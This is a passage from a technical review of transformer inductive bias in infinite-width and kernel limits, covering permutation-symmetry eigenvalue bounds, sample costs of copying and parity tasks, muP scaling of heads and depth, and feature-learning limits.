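Finally, the eigenvalues are non-negative, and their sum is the average of K(x, x) over the inputs. This is the typical squared output of a random network, which sensible scaling keeps near 1. If an irreducible representation has dimension D_R, its D_R equal eigenvalues have to fit into that sum, so

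λ ≤ 1/D_R.

The formula for learnability then implies that a function in the representation takes at least about σ²D_R examples to learn. Even without noise (σ² = 0), each function's average learnability is at most P/D_R when the data is symmetric, because all functions in the representation have the same average learnability and the total learnability is at most P.

### How fast the cost grows

With a vocabulary of two symbols, coded as 0 and 1, squaring a token leaves it unchanged. Every function of the context is then a polynomial in which no token appears to a power above one. Lavie and colleagues prove that these polynomials split into irreducible representations labelled (T − k, k), where k runs from 0 to at most T/2. The dimension of (T − k, k) is

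T! (T − 2k + 1) / ( k! (T − k + 1)! ),

which grows like T^k for fixed k.

| Representation | Example of a function in it | Dimension, T = 10 | Dimension, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, 0) | number of ones | 1 | 1 |
| (T − 1, 1) | x₁ − x₂ | 9 | 99 |
| (T − 2, 2) | (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄) | 35 | 4,850 |
| (T − 3, 3) | (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄)(x₅ − x₆) | 75 | 156,750 |

For σ² = 1, the dimension is also the minimum number of examples needed to learn half of the function. Making the context ten times longer multiplies this minimum by about 2,000 for k = 3 and leaves it unchanged for k = 0.

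The number k measures dependence on order, which is different from the degree of the polynomial. For example, the square of the number of ones involves every pair of tokens, but it has k = 0 because reordering the tokens doesn't change it. FIRST, which outputs the first symbol, lies almost entirely in k = 1. Learning it should take at least about T examples, which is consistent with experiments in which transformers learned FIRST at practical input lengths.

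The preference might also explain why the answers of Kharitonov and Chaabouni's transformer matched the middle-symbol rule rather than the fifth-symbol rule. Their four training strings also fit a third rule, "output the rarest symbol in the string", which ignores order entirely, while the fifth-symbol rule depends on a single position. However, the rarest-symbol and middle-symbol rules give the same answers on all their test strings, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the transformer learned.

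### A transformer with known eigenvalues

To test the theory, Lavie and colleagues generated sequences of two symbols from hidden Markov models, in which an unobserved state determines the probability of each symbol. The models had two states, which alternated at every step. One state produced the first symbol with probability p, and the other state produced it with probability q. Each sequence had its own p and q. The next token comes from the same state as the tokens two, four, six and so on places before it, so a good prediction depends on how often the first symbol occurred at those positions.

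These data have only partial permutation symmetry. Swapping two odd positions or two even positions leaves the probability of a sequence unchanged, but swapping an odd position with an even one can change it. The same argument applies to this smaller set of reorderings. Contrasts within the odd positions form one representation of dimension T/2 − 1, and contrasts within the even positions form another.

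To get exact eigenvalues, Lavie and colleagues replaced the softmax with division by T + 1 and made the feed-forward network linear. The kernel is then zero if the two inputs have different final tokens. Otherwise it is

K(x, x′) = (1/8) · 1/(T + 1)² · Σ_ab (m_ab + δ_ab)²,

where m_ab is 1 if token a of x is the same symbol as token b of x′, and δ_ab is 1 if a = b. Both are 0 otherwise. Apart from the division by length, this is the identity-attention kernel with independent positional encodings.

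The kernel can learn a space of 2T + 2 dimensions. Six of these dimensions consist of functions that stay the same under every allowed reordering. Four of their eigenvalues stay roughly constant as T grows, while the other two shrink like 1/T. The remaining 2T − 4 dimensions are the contrasts within odd or even positions, and their eigenvalues shrink like 1/T².

The two eigenvalues of order 1/T show that a low-dimensional representation does not guarantee a large eigenvalue. Their eigenfunctions contrast the odd positions with the even ones. No allowed reordering changes this contrast, so its representation has dimension 1 and the bound permits an eigenvalue as large as 1. But expanding the square in the kernel gives T² terms, most of which depend only on how often each symbol occurs overall. Only the T terms with a = b can distinguish odd positions from even ones, so the contrast's eigenvalue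 is smaller by a factor of about T.

The symmetry argument shows that functions that depend on token order are hard to learn, but it doesn't show that every function that ignores order is easy to learn. For example, reordering the context doesn't change whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, so the bound allows this function an eigenvalue of 1. Its actual eigenvalue is zero, and this kernel can't learn it, because the model can learn only functions that are linear in the context tokens, possibly multiplied by a function of the final token.

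The prediction task needs the contrast between odd and even positions, so the number of examples needed, P, should grow in proportion to T. The calculated test error fits this expectation, with the threshold at a constant ratio of P to T. Lavie and colleagues varied P at fixed T and T at fixed P, and exact regression with the infinite-width kernel agreed well with the calculated error. The test was also demanding because p and q ranged from 0 to 1 in the test sequences, while in the training sequences p lay between 0.40 and 0.43 and q between 0.50 and 0.53. Replacing the linear feed-forward network with a nonlinear one hardly changed how quickly the kernel learned each component.

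### Finite networks and softmax attention

Lavie and colleagues also trained a finite transformer with linear attention and a nonlinear feed-forward network on 8,000 sequences with p and q between 0 and 0.4. They used ordinary stochastic gradient descent for 10,000 passes through the data, then tested the model on sequences with larger probabilities than any in training. Its predictions stayed close to those of the infinite-width kernel, and both became only slightly less accurate, starting at a true probability of around 0.8.

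This is good evidence that the kernel can predict how a finite network extrapolates, but weak evidence for the preference itself. To leading order, the target contained no contrasts within the odd or even positions, so the network never had to learn the functions that should be slowest to learn. A direct test would train finite transformers on targets with k = 0, 1 and 2 and compare how many examples each target requires. Lavie and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether their results hold for a large transformer.

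For softmax attention with a linear feed-forward network, the eigenvalues were computed numerically at several context lengths T. The eigenvalues for functions unchanged by any allowed reordering stayed constant as T grew, and those for contrasts within odd or even positions fell like 1/T. These are the slowest declines the dimensions permit. On this dataset, the bound therefore gives the right scaling for softmax attention, although it was too loose for linear attention. This scaling also means that the number of examples needed for the prediction task no longer grows with T.

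A fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every position, needs a number of examples proportional to T for the same task. Its kernel has more symmetry than the transformer's, and more symmetry means larger irreducible representations. With suitable data, flipping the sign of a single token in both inputs changes nothing. These flips turn the total x₁ + x₂ + … into sums such as −x₁ + x₂ + …, so the total must share its eigenvalue with all the contrasts. In the small example, a kernel with only the first, position-by-position term gives all T linear functions the eigenvalue 1/(2T). The transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the total no longer has to share its eigenvalue with the contrasts and can have one that doesn't shrink with T.

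### Word order in real text

Language depends on word order, so the assumption of symmetric data seems wrong. Lavie and colleagues tested how wrong it is on WikiText-2, a standard text dataset for training language models. They cut about 10,000 samples to 101 tokens each and measured how pairs of words vary together across positions.

Lavie and colleagues split each word's occurrences into waves along the sequence, with 0, 1, 2 or more cycles, and then computed a matrix of correlations between words for each number of cycles. The wave with 0 cycles counts how often a word occurs, and the others measure how its occurrences differ between positions. If the text were fully symmetric, all the matrices with at least one cycle would be the same. The ones they sampled were very similar to each other and clearly different from the matrix for 0 cycles.

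For comparison, Lavie and colleagues built an artificial dataset with the same word frequencies but no sequential order. The matrices with at least one cycle were measurably more similar there than in WikiText-2, but the difference was small compared with the gap of about 0.6 in cosine similarity between them and the matrix for 0 cycles. They conclude that WikiText-2 has an approximate permutation symmetry.

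The test is not very sensitive to word order. Part of each matrix comes from comparing a position with itself. This part depends only on word frequencies, so it is the same for every number of cycles. Common pairs such as "of the" make the matrices differ, but they contribute little compared with the frequencies of the most common words. The matrices can therefore be very similar even if strong rules govern which word follows which.

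The measurement also covers only correlations between two tokens, so Lavie and colleagues limit their claim to targets that are linear in the context tokens, or to training sets of up to about T examples. Copying the previous token is a linear target. An induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it, depends on pairs of context tokens. Lavie and colleagues leave to later work whether text is symmetric in these higher-order correlations.

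Tasks of this kind may have different symmetries. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) considers tasks in which the answer depends on relations between tokens, not on their identities or absolute positions. We can often rename the tokens throughout such a sequence, or move a whole block of it, without changing the task, but shuffling individual tokens would destroy it.

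### Causal masks and structured positions

Common architectural choices break the kernel's symmetry. A causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, has no effect in the single-block model because only the final token attends, and no tokens follow it. In a deeper transformer, earlier tokens attend too. The mask lets the second token attend to two tokens and the hundredth to a hundred, so positions 2 and 100 differ even before training.

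The effect can be large. Consider a two-layer network with no residual connections, in which each layer averages every token it can attend to. With 100 tokens and no mask, each token contributes 1% of the final output. With a causal mask, the first token contributes 5.2% because it enters all 100 averages in the first layer, while the last token enters only one and contributes 0.01%. Residual connections would reduce the difference, but a kernel like this would still favour functions of early tokens over functions of late ones.

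*Transformers' Spectral Bias and The Symmetric Group*, a conference poster by Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel on the same work, ties the symmetry to learned positional encodings, which start out as independent random vectors. Many transformers instead use encodings that reflect the distance between positions. Sinusoidal encodings assign each position the values of several sine and cosine waves, so nearby positions get similar vectors. Rotary encodings rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so the attention score depends on the distance between two tokens. With either encoding, swapping two distant positions changes the kernel.

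In the small example, we can introduce distance by replacing the first term with

½ · (1/T) Σ_ab R_ab x_a x′_b, where R_ab = cos(2π(a − b)/T).

This corresponds to encodings made from one sine and one cosine wave, each with a single cycle over the sequence. The total keeps an eigenvalue of 0.5, two contrasts shaped like the waves have eigenvalues of 0.25 each, and all other contrasts have zero. For T = 100 and σ² = 1, the kernel needs about 4 examples to learn half of either contrast, compared with 200 for independent encodings. The sine-shaped contrast is positive in the first half of the sequence and negative in the second, so it clearly depends on token order, yet it is almost as easy to learn as the total.

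Symmetry no longer rules this out. The kernel's remaining symmetries are shifting all positions around a circle and reversing their order, and the group they form has irreducible representations of dimension 1 or 2. The upper bound on any function's eigenvalue is therefore at least ½ at every context length.

Using more waves makes more functions learnable, but each function gets a smaller share. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) says that most statistical analyses use waves of a single frequency, while its own analysis needs many frequencies. With A frequencies, each encoding has 2A numbers, so the first term of the small example could support at most 2A independent functions. Structured encodings thus replace a general bias against using order with a preference for particular kinds of order dependence, usually those that vary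 slowly along the sequence.

### A bound for data that are not symmetric

The symmetry of the data is easier to do without. Lavie and Ringel (2024), in *Demystifying Spectral Bias on Real-World Data*, train the kernel on any dataset but measure what it has learned on a separate, symmetric distribution. For text, this could be sequences of tokens drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary. Let φ be an eigenfunction of the kernel on the symmetric distribution, with eigenvalue λ, and let φ also be the target. The learnability of φ, measured on the symmetric distribution, is then at most

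(λP/σ²) · (average of φ² over the training inputs).

The proof begins by expanding the kernel as K(x, x′) = Σⱼ λⱼ φⱼ(x) φⱼ(x′), which holds for any inputs that the symmetric distribution can produce, whatever dataset they come from. Substituting this expansion into the regression formula f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ K(x, xᵢ) shows that the coefficient of φⱼ in the prediction is λⱼ Σᵢ cᵢ φⱼ(xᵢ). The norm of c is at most 1/σ² times the norm of the label vector, so the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

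The eigenvalue λ comes from the symmetric distribution, so the bound λ ≤ 1/D_R still applies. The training data enter only through the average of φ². This factor is 1 for typical data from the symmetric distribution, but it can be much larger for other data. Lavie and Ringel give an example in which each input is d numbers and the target is the first number. Learning this target takes about σ²d examples on symmetric data. If the training inputs vary only in the first number, with d times the variance, the average of φ² is d and learning takes only about σ² examples.

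Lavie and Ringel tested the theory with the kernel of a fully connected network, not a transformer, on three image datasets, CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST and MNIST, after reducing each image to 18 numbers. On all three, the kernel learned linear functions before polynomials of higher degree, and in most cases the bound gave a good estimate of how many examples the kernel needed to learn each function. The ranking held even though the images have no exact rotational symmetry.

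A predictor can have a large error on the symmetric distribution and still make no errors on real data. Suppose the target is the product of an even number of entries, each +1 or −1, and all the entries in a training input are equal. The product is then always 1, so a constant prediction is perfect on such data, though useless on random inputs. Lavie and Ringel also bound the error on the real data, using the average ratio between the probabilities that the real and symmetric distributions assign to an input. For real text and uniformly random tokens, this ratio would be so large that we could learn almost nothing from those bounds about performance on text.

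Dropping the assumption that the data are symmetric also doesn't restore the kernel's symmetry. The bound holds for any kernel, but without that symmetry there are no large representations to keep λ small, so causal masks in deep networks and structured encodings remain a problem.

### Half a billion examples to copy a token

Lavie and Ringel apply their bound to a copying head, which outputs at each position the token that came just before it. They use a transformer kernel without a causal mask, and take uniformly random tokens as the symmetric distribution. With a vocabulary of V words, this distribution is symmetric under reordering the positions and also under renaming the words. The part of the copying function that is hardest to learn belongs to a representation whose dimension is about T × V. Each input token is one word out of V, which keeps the average of φ² from growing much above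 1 on any text. Copying therefore takes at least about

P ≈ σ²TV

examples, however the text is arranged.

For T = 8,192 and V = 65,536, the product TV is about 540 million. Lavie and Ringel compare this with a 2022 observation by Olsson and colleagues that transformers of various sizes consistently formed induction heads after about a billion tokens. But P counts whole sequences, not tokens, and 540 million sequences of 8,192 tokens contain about 4.4 trillion tokens. If σ² were close to 1, the kernel would need over 4,000 times as much text as the real transformers did.

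The comparison depends heavily on σ², which has no obvious value for a trained language model. The bound is proportional to σ², so it vanishes as σ² goes to zero, and Lavie and Ringel list noise-free regression on real data as an open problem. But if σ² is not tiny, the gap most likely arises because real transformers do not learn copying the way this kernel does.

The positional encodings may be one reason. If they are independent random vectors, they don't show which positions are adjacent, so learning to copy from position 4 to 5 helps little with copying from 5 to 6. An encoding based on distance would make both cases follow one rule and could remove much of the factor T. Similarly, the factor V comes from treating all words as unrelated. A network that changes its internal representations during training can learn one copying rule for many words, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

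Copying takes an enormous number of examples to learn under this kernel, but it is one of the simplest operations to carry out once a network has learned it. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, make the general point that functions that take many examples to learn are not necessarily hard to compute.

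## Limits in which the network still learns features

The main objection to lazy limits is that their kernel stays fixed throughout training. A trained transformer can learn to attend to the few tokens that determine the answer, but the kernel in a lazy limit averages over random attention patterns, even if the labels depend on only three tokens.

### Three relevant tokens out of a hundred

Suppose each of T = 100 tokens is independently +1 or −1, and the target is the product of the tokens at three fixed positions, such as x₁₇x₄₂x₈₈. This function is a parity because it equals −1 exactly when an odd number of the three tokens are −1. Each training example gives the whole sequence and its label, but not which positions matter.

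There are 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, and the corresponding products span a space that splits into irreducible representations of dimension 1, 99, 4,850 and 156,750. Reordering the tokens can turn any product into any other, so each product has the same fraction of its squared norm in a given representation, equal to the representation's dimension divided by 161,700. About 97% of the target's squared norm therefore lies in the largest representation, where all functions are equally hard for a permutation-symmetric kernel to learn. With σ² = 1, learning half of this part takes at least 156,750 examples. Even without label noise, it takes at least 78,375.

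Structured positional encodings break the symmetry, but they don't solve the problem. Because the 161,700 products are orthogonal, their learnabilities under any fixed kernel add up to at most P, the number of training examples. After 10,000 examples, the average learnability is therefore at most about 6%. A kernel could learn some products much faster, such as those of neighboring positions, but only by learning others more slowly.

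Yet the examples have to supply only log₂ 161,700 ≈ 17 bits of information to single out one of the 161,700 triples, and each label can provide up to one bit. A wrong triple predicts each label correctly half the time, so after 24 examples the expected number of wrong triples that still fit is 161,699/2²⁴ ≈ 0.01. A search through all the triples would then almost certainly find the right one.

A kernel that compared only the three relevant tokens would also learn quickly. Three binary tokens allow eight independent functions. If each of these functions had eigenvalue 1/8, the kernel would learn half of the parity from eight examples with σ² = 1. But someone would have to choose this kernel in advance, because a lazy network cannot learn it.

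### How few examples attention could need

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) show in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* that attention is well suited to functions of a few tokens. To compute the parity, a head can attend equally to the three relevant positions and output the average of their tokens. This average is −1, −1/3, 1/3 or 1, which a feed-forward network can map to −1, +1, −1 and +1. The weights can stay small even for long inputs. For example, the norm of the query matrix only needs to grow like log T for the softmax to concentrate on the right positions.

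The main theorem estimates how many noticeably different functions transformers can compute on P training inputs when their weight matrices stay below certain norms. Because softmax weights sum to one, changing every score by at most δ changes a head's output by at most a constant times δ, however many tokens there are. So it is enough to approximate the scores at the P × T tokens in the training set, and the logarithm of the number of functions this requires grows only like log(PT). The number of examples that guarantees a small gap between training and test error therefore grows roughly like log T. Going from 100 to 10,000 tokens doubles log T but makes the largest representation in the parity example about a million times larger.

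The theorem assumes that training has found weights that fit the examples and satisfy the norm limits. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds such weights, or that it is more likely to find them than larger weights that also fit. The theorem also assumes fixed positional encodings. If training can adjust the encodings freely, the dependence on T could become linear.

Edelman and colleagues also trained transformers on the AND of three hidden bits, which is 1 only if all three are 1. The number of examples they needed grew more slowly than T. With T = 400, a transformer overfitted 100 examples but learned the correct rule from 200. An AND is easier to learn than a parity because each of the three bits is correlated with the answer by itself, whereas in a parity even two of the three relevant bits together are uncorrelated with it.

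Transformers nevertheless learned parities of three bits out of 10, 15 or 20 when they received new examples at every step. The loss stayed at the level of random guessing for a while and then fell abruptly. This is surprising because lower bounds imply that batch gradient descent needs on the order of T³ steps to learn a parity of three bits out of T. Edelman and colleagues leave open why training succeeds. With T = 20 there are only 1,140 possible triples, so the experiment gives little indication of what would happen with 100 tokens.

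### What a kernel limit loses

Very wide networks without attention can also lose the ability to adapt. In *The Limitations of Large Width in Neural Networks*, Pleiss and Cunningham (2021) wanted to separate this effect from the extra capacity that width normally adds. They studied deep Gaussian processes, in which each unit of each layer is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. These models can approximate essentially any function at any width, so adding units does not increase their capacity. Pleiss and Cunningham proved that the models collapse to a single-layer Gaussian process in the infinite-width limit.

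The reason is the same as for random attention with more and more heads. The kernels from different random draws become alike, until the data can no longer affect which kernel is used. In one example, a two-layer process of width 1 fitted a noisy step function, including the jump. Wider versions approached a kernel that treats all locations alike, and they could not fit the jump.

Pleiss and Cunningham found that the best width for deep Gaussian processes was often 1 or 2. Ordinary networks trained with a penalty on large weights did best with at most 16 hidden units on small datasets and about 500 on CIFAR-10, and further width made them worse. The trend did not necessarily hold for networks trained with little or no penalty, and they did not test transformers. They note that other ways of scaling the weights may avoid the kernel limit. Their results are therefore a reason for caution about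 width under lazy scaling, but don't show that width is harmful in general.

### Maximal-update parameterisation

Maximal-update parameterisation, or muP, is a set of rules for scaling initial weights, outputs and learning rates with width so that the network keeps learning features at every width. In the one-layer network with its output divided by d, the gradient with respect to a single weight wᵢ is about 1/d. A learning rate proportional to d cancels this factor, so each weight moves by roughly the same amount per step at any width. The output is an average over the d units, so the size of its change also stays roughly the same as width grows.

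Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, apply these rules to transformers. For a network of fixed depth trained by stochastic gradient descent, the rules are:

- Hidden layers start with weights of size about 1 and divide their sums by √d.
- The output layer divides by γ₀d, where the constant γ₀ controls how much the features change relative to the output.
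- The learning rate is proportional to d.
- Attention layers divide their scores by n instead of √n.

Greg Yang and colleagues introduced the rule for attention and found that it made training more stable and made learning rates tuned at one head dimension work better at others. Bordelon and colleagues leave the scaling of the scores open and ask which choices have a limit.

They describe the limits with dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics for systems with very many interacting parts. Bordelon and colleagues explain its central idea as follows: in the limit, neurons stay statistically independent throughout training and influence each other only through averages over all neurons. One of these averages is the kernel

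H(x, x′, t, t′) = (1/d) h(x, t) · h(x′, t′),

where h(x, t) is a token's vector for input x after t training steps. The kernels determine how a typical neuron changes, and averaging over typical neurons gives the kernels back, so the two have to be solved for together.

Inductive bias is therefore much harder to calculate than in a lazy limit. Each layer has a kernel for every pair of training steps, and these kernels all depend on the batches of data used so far. Bordelon and colleagues say that solving the equations takes too much computation in realistic settings, so their experiments use large finite networks. The theory also keeps the batch size, the number of training steps and the context length fixed while the model grows.

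### Heads that all learn the same pattern

The first limit takes the head dimension n to infinity and keeps the number of heads fixed. The usual argument for dividing the attention scores by n instead of √n is that training aligns queries with keys, so the n terms in their dot product no longer cancel and the sum grows like n.

Bordelon and colleagues show that this argument isn't conclusive. With division by √n, the scores can still change by a finite amount when each entry of a query or key moves by only about 1/√n. But this requires initial query and key weights that grow with n, which cause the gradients passed back through the network to diverge as n grows, after two or more steps of gradient descent. A stable feature-learning limit therefore requires division by n.

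With division by n, all scores start at zero in the limit. Each later change in a score depends on averages over the n coordinates of the head's queries and keys. In an infinitely large head, these averages are not random and are the same in every head. All heads in a layer therefore learn the same attention pattern, so multi-head attention can do no more than a single head. For example, the layer could not use one head to attend to the previous word and another to attend to the subject of the sentence. It would have to combine both in one weighted average.

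To test this prediction, Bordelon and colleagues trained vision transformers, which use patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-5M, a set of several million generated images resembling CIFAR-10. They compared models with different head dimensions n after 2,500 training steps. When the attention scores were divided by n, their variance across heads fell roughly as 1/n². When they were divided by √n, the variance did not fall as n increased.

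Because most transformers divide by √n, the collapse shows only that their behavior has no stable feature-learning limit as n grows, not how they behave at any particular size. The limit studied by Sakai and colleagues has the same problem. They kept H fixed, divided by √n and found that heads remain different at initialisation. Their formula describes the untrained network well, but it cannot simply be extended to feature learning by gradient descent.

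### Infinitely many heads

If the number of heads H goes to infinity while n stays fixed, the heads remain different, and each follows its own random path through training, independently of the others. The rest of the network depends only on averages over heads, which become deterministic. Hron and colleagues found a distribution of attention patterns at initialisation, and Bordelon and colleagues show that a distribution persists during training. Unlike in the lazy limit, this distribution changes by a finite amount, so the heads can learn to attend to the tokens that matter.

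The experiments support this limit best in early training. At initialisation, the squared error between the kernels of an eight-layer vision transformer with n = 4 and their limit fell in proportion to 1/H. Bordelon and colleagues then trained two-layer models with between 16 and 2,048 heads on CIFAR-5M, each from ten random initialisations. Models with more heads generally had lower test loss and varied less between runs. Early in training, the squared difference between a model's outputs and those of the limit also fell as 1/H, but later in training it fell more slowly as H grew. Bordelon and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this slowdown to the low rank of the kernels in finite networks.

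Nobody could compute the infinite-head limit, so the comparison used the average output of the widest models instead. Averaging removes random differences between runs but keeps any error that all the widest models share. This average could therefore differ from the true limit, especially late in training, when convergence is slow. Late differences matter because inductive bias concerns the function a network has learned by the end of training.

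### Depth can freeze attention

The behavior of a very deep transformer depends on how much each layer adds to the token vectors. Bordelon and colleagues multiply the contribution of every attention and feed-forward block by D^−α, where D is the depth and α is between 1/2 and 1. As layers are added, the vectors in the untrained network grow without bound if α is below 1/2, and the updates inside the blocks grow without bound if α is above 1.

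At initialisation, the contributions are random and partly cancel, so the size of their sum is about √D × D^−α. For α = 1/2 this is a constant. For α = 1 it is 1/√D, so an infinitely deep network hardly changes its input before training.

Training has the opposite dependence on α. The learning rate is set so that the token vectors change by a finite total amount, with each layer contributing about 1/D. The attention scores within a layer then change by about D^(α−1). For α = 1, this change is constant, so attention can learn at any depth. For α = 1/2, it is 1/√D, so going from 4 to 64 layers reduces the change to a quarter. In the limit, the weights inside every attention and feed-forward block are frozen for any α below 1. The token vectors still change because tiny changes in infinitely many layers add up.

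We therefore have to choose between a structured network at initialisation (D^−1/2) and attention that learns (D^−1). Bordelon and colleagues prefer D^−1 for transformers. The drawback appeared in their vision experiments, where models with 64 layers learned more slowly at first than models with four. But by the end of one pass through CIFAR-5M, the kernels of the deep and shallow models were quite similar.

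In the most extreme case, n and D both go to infinity with D^−1/2 scaling. The attention scores start at zero because they are divided by n, and they stay at zero because the query and key weights are frozen. Throughout training, each attention layer therefore just averages over all tokens, or over all earlier ones if there is a causal mask.

Such a network could still represent the parity of three fixed positions. Its feed-forward layers receive each token with its positional encoding, so with suitable weights they could suppress the 97 irrelevant tokens before the tokens are averaged. But no attention layer can use one token's content to determine which others it attends to, which is what an induction head does.

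### The choice of limit changes the apparent bias

The same architecture thus has quite different attention layers depending on which sizes go to infinity and how its layers are scaled.

| Sizes that go to infinity | Layer scaling | Attention during training |
|---|---|---|
| n | Depth fixed | All heads in a layer learn the same pattern |
| H | Depth fixed | Heads learn different patterns |
| H and D | D^−1 | Heads differ, and query and key weights keep learning |
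| H and D | D^−1/2 | Heads differ, but scores change only because the incoming token vectors change |
| n and D | D^−1/2 | Every layer averages over all tokens |

A preference that appears in only one of these limits may be due to the limit and not to transformers. For example, the last row might suggest that transformers strongly prefer functions of simple averages, but the middle row and the row above it do not support this conclusion, although all three rows describe the same kind of network.

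The sizes of real models often don't indicate which limit is appropriate. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each and a head dimension of 128, so none of these three numbers is much larger than the others. We can instead check how real models respond when one size increases.

The May 2024 version of the paper by Bordelon and colleagues includes such a test on language. They trained small language models on C4, a large collection of web text, for 10,000 steps with Adam, the optimiser that most developers use for transformers. The base model had four layers and eight heads of dimension 8, with D^−1 scaling. They then increased the number of heads, the head dimension or the number of layers, one at a time, up to 128 heads, a head dimension of 128 or 64 layers.

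Adding heads improved the training loss, which appeared to level off at around 5 and was slightly better when the attention scores were divided by √n rather than n. Increasing the head dimension helped about as much with division by n, and substantially more with division by √n. Adding layers made little or no difference with either scaling. The largest improvement therefore came from larger heads with the standard √n scaling, a combination that has no stable limit.

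Bordelon and colleagues see this as evidence that diversity among heads is useful, as the theory suggests. The comparison holds width fixed at 1,024, with either 128 heads of dimension 8 or 8 heads of dimension 128. But the two scaling rules also differ in the size of the initial scores and in how far queries and keys move, so diversity may not be the only cause. The models were also far from fully trained, since a loss of 5 nats is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 150 equally likely tokens. The finding about depth is weaker still, because D^−1 scaling is expected to slow early training in deep models.

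Two further gaps separate the theory from this experiment. The exact equations cover stochastic gradient descent, but only rough scaling arguments exist for Adam. The theory also fixes the number of training steps, whereas developers train larger models for longer. Bordelon and colleagues expect finite-size effects to become significant when training time grows with the model.

### Convergence with infinitely many heads and layers

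*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) treats one feature-learning limit rigorously. Its transformer has only attention layers. At each depth, the infinitely many heads form a probability distribution over query and value weights. The infinitely many layers form a continuum through which the tokens move along smooth paths, as with D^−1 scaling. The input is also a distribution of tokens, so the results hold for any context length.

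Barboni and colleagues prove that gradient descent in infinitely small steps changes the distributions of weights in a well-defined and unique way. They also prove that the loss converges to its global minimum at a geometric rate if the initial loss is small enough and the tangent kernel is injective. Injectivity means that any remaining training error produces a non-zero gradient, so training cannot get stuck.

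Much of the paper is about when the tangent kernel has this property. For a training input with tokens y₁, …, y_T, consider the function

g(z) = log( (1/T) Σⱼ exp(z · yⱼ) ).

The gradient of g at z is the average of the tokens under softmax attention with query z, so g encodes every average that a head could compute from this input. The kernel is injective exactly when the functions g of the different training inputs are linearly independent, ignoring constant and linear terms. This is almost certain if the tokens are independent draws from a continuous distribution. It fails if two inputs contain the same tokens in a different order and the token vectors don't encode position, because both inputs then have the same g.

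Barboni and colleagues modify standard attention by fixing the key matrix and adding a bias vector to the queries. Fixing the key matrix does not restrict what a head can compute, because the query matrix can absorb the key matrix. The proof of injectivity requires the bias vector.

The requirement of a small initial loss is more restrictive. It means that the weights do not have to move far, and the proof relies on the tangent kernel staying positive as they move. The limit allows features to change substantially, but the convergence theorem applies close to the starting point, where training is most like kernel regression. The theorem also establishes convergence to a global minimum without determining which function the transformer learns when many fit the training data equally well, so it leaves inductive bias unexplained.

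### Which functions a feature-learning limit prefers

*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) derives preferred functions from a feature-learning limit, though for fully connected networks instead of transformers. The inputs are strings of T symbols, each +1 or −1, and the network's output is divided by its width d. The paper ranks functions by how unlikely a random network is to compute them. The probability that a network's mean squared error on a target function is at most ε decays roughly like e^(−sd) as d grows. The rate s, called the reduced entropy, measures the target's complexity.

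For networks of fixed depth, they prove that three conditions are equivalent, up to some slack in the accuracy:

1. The reduced entropy s grows at most polynomially with T.
2. The infinitely wide network can learn the target from a number of examples that is polynomial in T.
3. A network whose width and weights are polynomial in T can compute the target with small error.

Put simply, the infinitely wide network generalises well on the functions that small networks can compute.

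One half of the proof turns a small network into a wide one by replacing each neuron with many noisy copies. Because there are few neurons to copy, a random wide network has a reasonable chance, by the standard of e^(−sd), of resembling the result. The other half shrinks a wide network. The eigenvalues of each layer's kernel add up to at most 1, so at most 1/λ₀ of them can exceed a threshold λ₀. Vaintrob and Hänni keep the few directions with large eigenvalues, where the data have shaped the features. They replace the others with new random noise and show that this hardly affects the output. A polynomial number of neurons is then enough to reproduce the learned function on every input.

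For parities, this ranking can differ greatly from that of a lazy limit. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 positions out of 100, so under any fixed kernel the learnability of a 50-token parity is on average at most P/10²⁹. A network with about 50 hidden units can compute any of these parities, so by the theorem the number of examples needed in the feature-learning limit is only polynomial in T. The theorem doesn't separate the two limits for parities of three tokens, because a symmetric kernel needs about T³/6 examples, which is already polynomial. It also doesn't imply that 24 examples would be enough in that case.

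The theorem concerns Bayesian learning, which samples the network's weights from a distribution that favors low training error. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training algorithms learn this way, and for parities the difference is likely to be very large. The lower bound that Edelman and colleagues cite for batch gradient descent grows like T^k for a parity of k tokens, so with k = 50 and T = 100 it is on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ steps. A feature-learning limit can therefore favor a function that gradient descent would never find in practice.

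## The preference for tasks that are cheap to compute

The rankings of functions so far have measured how hard a function is to learn. Functions also differ in how many operations they take to compute once the method is known. Davidovich and Ringel argue that an infinitely wide transformer trained on few examples ends up with a function that takes few operations to compute, even though unlimited width lets it express practically any function, including ones that take very long to compute.

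### Algorithmic capture

Davidovich and Ringel wanted a criterion that separates learning a method from interpolating between examples. Suppose we train a transformer on inputs of up to T₀ tokens until its error rate is below δ. We then pick a larger size T and continue training on new examples of sizes up to T. The transformer has captured the task if, for every T above T₀, at most

C log(T/T₀)

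new examples bring its error rate at size T below δ. The constant C can depend on δ but not on T. The criterion has to hold for every sufficiently small δ, although T₀ and the first training set may grow as δ shrinks.

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the input length, so each doubling of the length adds the same number of examples. Going from 50 tokens to 10,000 takes about 7.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 100 examples, inputs 200 times as long need only about 760 more.

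Requiring little computation does not guarantee that a task can be captured. Copying the previous token requires about as little computation as a task can, but Lavie and Ringel's kernel cannot capture it if σ² is fixed, because the number of examples the kernel needs then grows at least in proportion to T.

### Cost on typical inputs

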